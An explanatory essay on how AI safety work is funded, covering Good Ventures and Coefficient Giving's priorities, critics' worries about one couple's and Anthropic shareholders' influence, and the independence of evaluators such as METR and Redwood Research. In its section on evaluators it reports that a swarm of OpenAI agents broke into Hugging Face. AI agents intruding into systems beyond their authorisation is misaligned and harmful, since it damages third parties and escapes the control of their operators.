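In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave several areas that made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grants, and that it had no immediate plans to enter new causes. In the discussion that followed, Moskovitz said that every cause took some of his energy as well as his money, and that he had little to spare for work he wasn't convinced by. His political giving that year had left him anxious about retribution.

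Readers worried about the effect on AI policy. Muehlhauser wrote that work with conservatives was urgent and neglected, and that he often recommended it to "several funders". One reader noticed that he hadn't mentioned Good Ventures, and Muehlhauser confirmed that the foundation did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre AI advocacy. He said his team had found other donors for such work and that good projects were scarcer than money.

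One critic doubted this. The critic believed that Good Ventures supplied at least 95 percent of the money Open Philanthropy influenced and that other donors rejected most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, so an area the couple disliked would lose most of its funding. The critic also suspected that staff would struggle to judge such work fairly because they needed to stay on good terms with their main donor, and that a group could lose its grant for publicly criticising Moskovitz.

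Muehlhauser denied the 95 percent figure, especially for his own team, and said Open Philanthropy had helped direct tens of millions of dollars from other donors to catastrophic risk work in the past year. Both sides may be nearly right, since the critic put Good Ventures' giving at about $600 million a year, and other donors would need to give only a little over $30 million to bring its share below 95 percent. Even at 90 percent, the couple's preferences would matter far more than anyone else's.

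Habryka had helped build Tallinn's fund and Lightspeed Grants, partly to bring in donors who didn't depend on Open Philanthropy. He said Open Philanthropy had declined to pay for this work and repeatedly discouraged him from doing it. Moskovitz replied that the field had lost valuable time, and he accepted much of the responsibility. Tallinn's money had reached the pause projects through Lightspeed, so the lost time probably mattered to people whom Good Ventures was unlikely to fund.

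On 1 October 2025, Good Ventures became willing to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case. The change came two weeks before Sacks attacked Anthropic, so it was not a response to that attack, though Republicans had controlled Washington since January.

The following month Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, partly to distinguish itself from Good Ventures, and divided its work into funds that other donors could join. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Coefficient would concentrate on advising major donors, particularly those willing to support complicated or hard-to-explain work. By March 2026 Coefficient had raised more than $300 million from other donors over several years, but that money was for global health and wellbeing. In AI safety, the obvious new donors were people who owned shares in AI companies.

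### Who pays the evaluators

The case for philanthropic money is strongest for evaluators, because otherwise the company they are examining often pays them. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, to investigate. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reported that Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

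Coefficient had awarded Redwood $36,566,000 the previous November, enough to fund PauseAI US at its 2024 budget of about $300,000 a year for more than a century. Technical research needs expensive staff and computing, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it gives a sense of the largest funder's priorities.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, defended the arrangement in his September interview with Smith. He said that Redwood would not exist without philanthropy, that governments move more slowly, and that "you don't necessarily want [the companies] regulating themselves". He added that regulators might later hire the experts whom philanthropists were paying now, which is almost the same as the last part of Karnofsky's playbook.

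Smith told Berger that some people saw Coefficient as the "Anthropic Foundation". Berger replied that it definitely was not and had no personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. But Smith described Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expected it to become one of the two main channels for new AI fortunes. An organisation whose donors own Anthropic shares might be tempted to go easy on Anthropic and be hard on OpenAI. Nobody has produced evidence that this affected Redwood's work.

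One widely used estimate put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. Giving away a tenth of that each year would mean $37 billion in annual donations, more than 90 times Coefficient's estimated AI safety grants in 2025. Most of the money will surely go to causes other than AI safety, and some may never be donated. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much Coefficient would receive, because Anthropic's donors were separate individuals.

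The figures can change quickly. In March 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer estimated the founders' pledge alone at $37.8 billion. At the $965 billion valuation that Fortune reported in June, the pledge would be worth about $96 billion if the founders' holdings were unchanged.

TNW concluded that if donors with AI shares pay for the scrutiny of AI companies, a fall in those shares would shrink the budget for scrutiny just as the need for it grew. It is less certain that the need would grow, because companies that are short of money might also train fewer dangerous models. But they may also cut their own safety staff, which would make a loss of funding for outside evaluators more harmful.

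Coefficient had asked for other donors who could correct its blind spots. Anthropic's employees are an odd fit for that role. They would make AI safety groups less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, but many of them have the same friends, belong to the same movement and have an interest in the same company.

METR has the strictest known rule against this. It told Transformer that it accepts no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It said it was usually stricter in practice and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large laboratories. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from the laboratories' employees.

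Even METR's rule, as Transformer reported it, didn't mention outside investors. Tallinn's fund recommended $548,000 for METR in 2025, of which $428,000 depended on matching donations. A ban on donations from anyone with shares in an AI company might leave METR very short of donors. Publishing its donors' holdings would be easier and would let readers of its reports judge for themselves.

One critic has proposed a test of whether Anthropic's wealth is distorting the field. If it is, donations from the company's shareholders would supply more than 40 percent of AI safety nonprofits' funding within five years, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI development would grow more slowly than the rest. It is too early to apply the test, but Tallinn's grants don't fit the second prediction so far. Between 2024 and 2025, the amount his fund recommended for METR rose less than threefold, while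 the amount for MIRI rose about thirtyfold from a very low base.

### Who lets the evaluators in

An evaluator's independence depends on access as well as funding. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, and only because OpenAI had asked them to.

A bank examiner works for the government and has legal authority, so the bank cannot turn the examiner away. An evaluator that comes by invitation has no such protection, and if it wants to be invited back, it has a reason to be tactful, whoever pays its salaries.

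Philanthropists can't solve that problem by giving evaluators more money. They can fund an evaluator that is willing to end its work with a company, but only a law can require the company to give the evaluator access again.

| Objection | Reply | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The funders had a personal interest in Anthropic's success | Levine in 2023: nobody was acting for financial gain | Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board. Moskovitz reportedly moved $500 million of its shares into a nonprofit vehicle. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy, then joined Anthropic |
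| Paying for standards makes scaling respectable | Muehlhauser: the companies' precautions are inadequate, and grantees should criticise them more | Open Philanthropy funded supporters of SB 1047 but apparently not PauseAI US. Tallinn gave $138,900 to three pause projects in 2023 and offered MIRI $1.6 million in 2025 |
| Money for work on catastrophe crowds out present harms | Muehlhauser: grantees disagree even about whether AI could cause a catastrophe | Open Philanthropy's team kept its focus on catastrophe. Tallinn's fund created a Fairness Track, which recommended $4.1 million over two years |
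| One couple's preferences decide what gets funded | Muehlhauser: other donors can support what Good Ventures won't | Good Ventures opened up to more conservative policy work in October 2025. Coefficient began to seek other donors but remained by far the largest funder |
| Evaluators depend on people with an interest in the result | Berger: philanthropy is better than letting companies regulate themselves | Coefficient gave Redwood $36.6 million. METR refused money from AI companies and their executives. OpenAI let Redwood and METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in on its premises |
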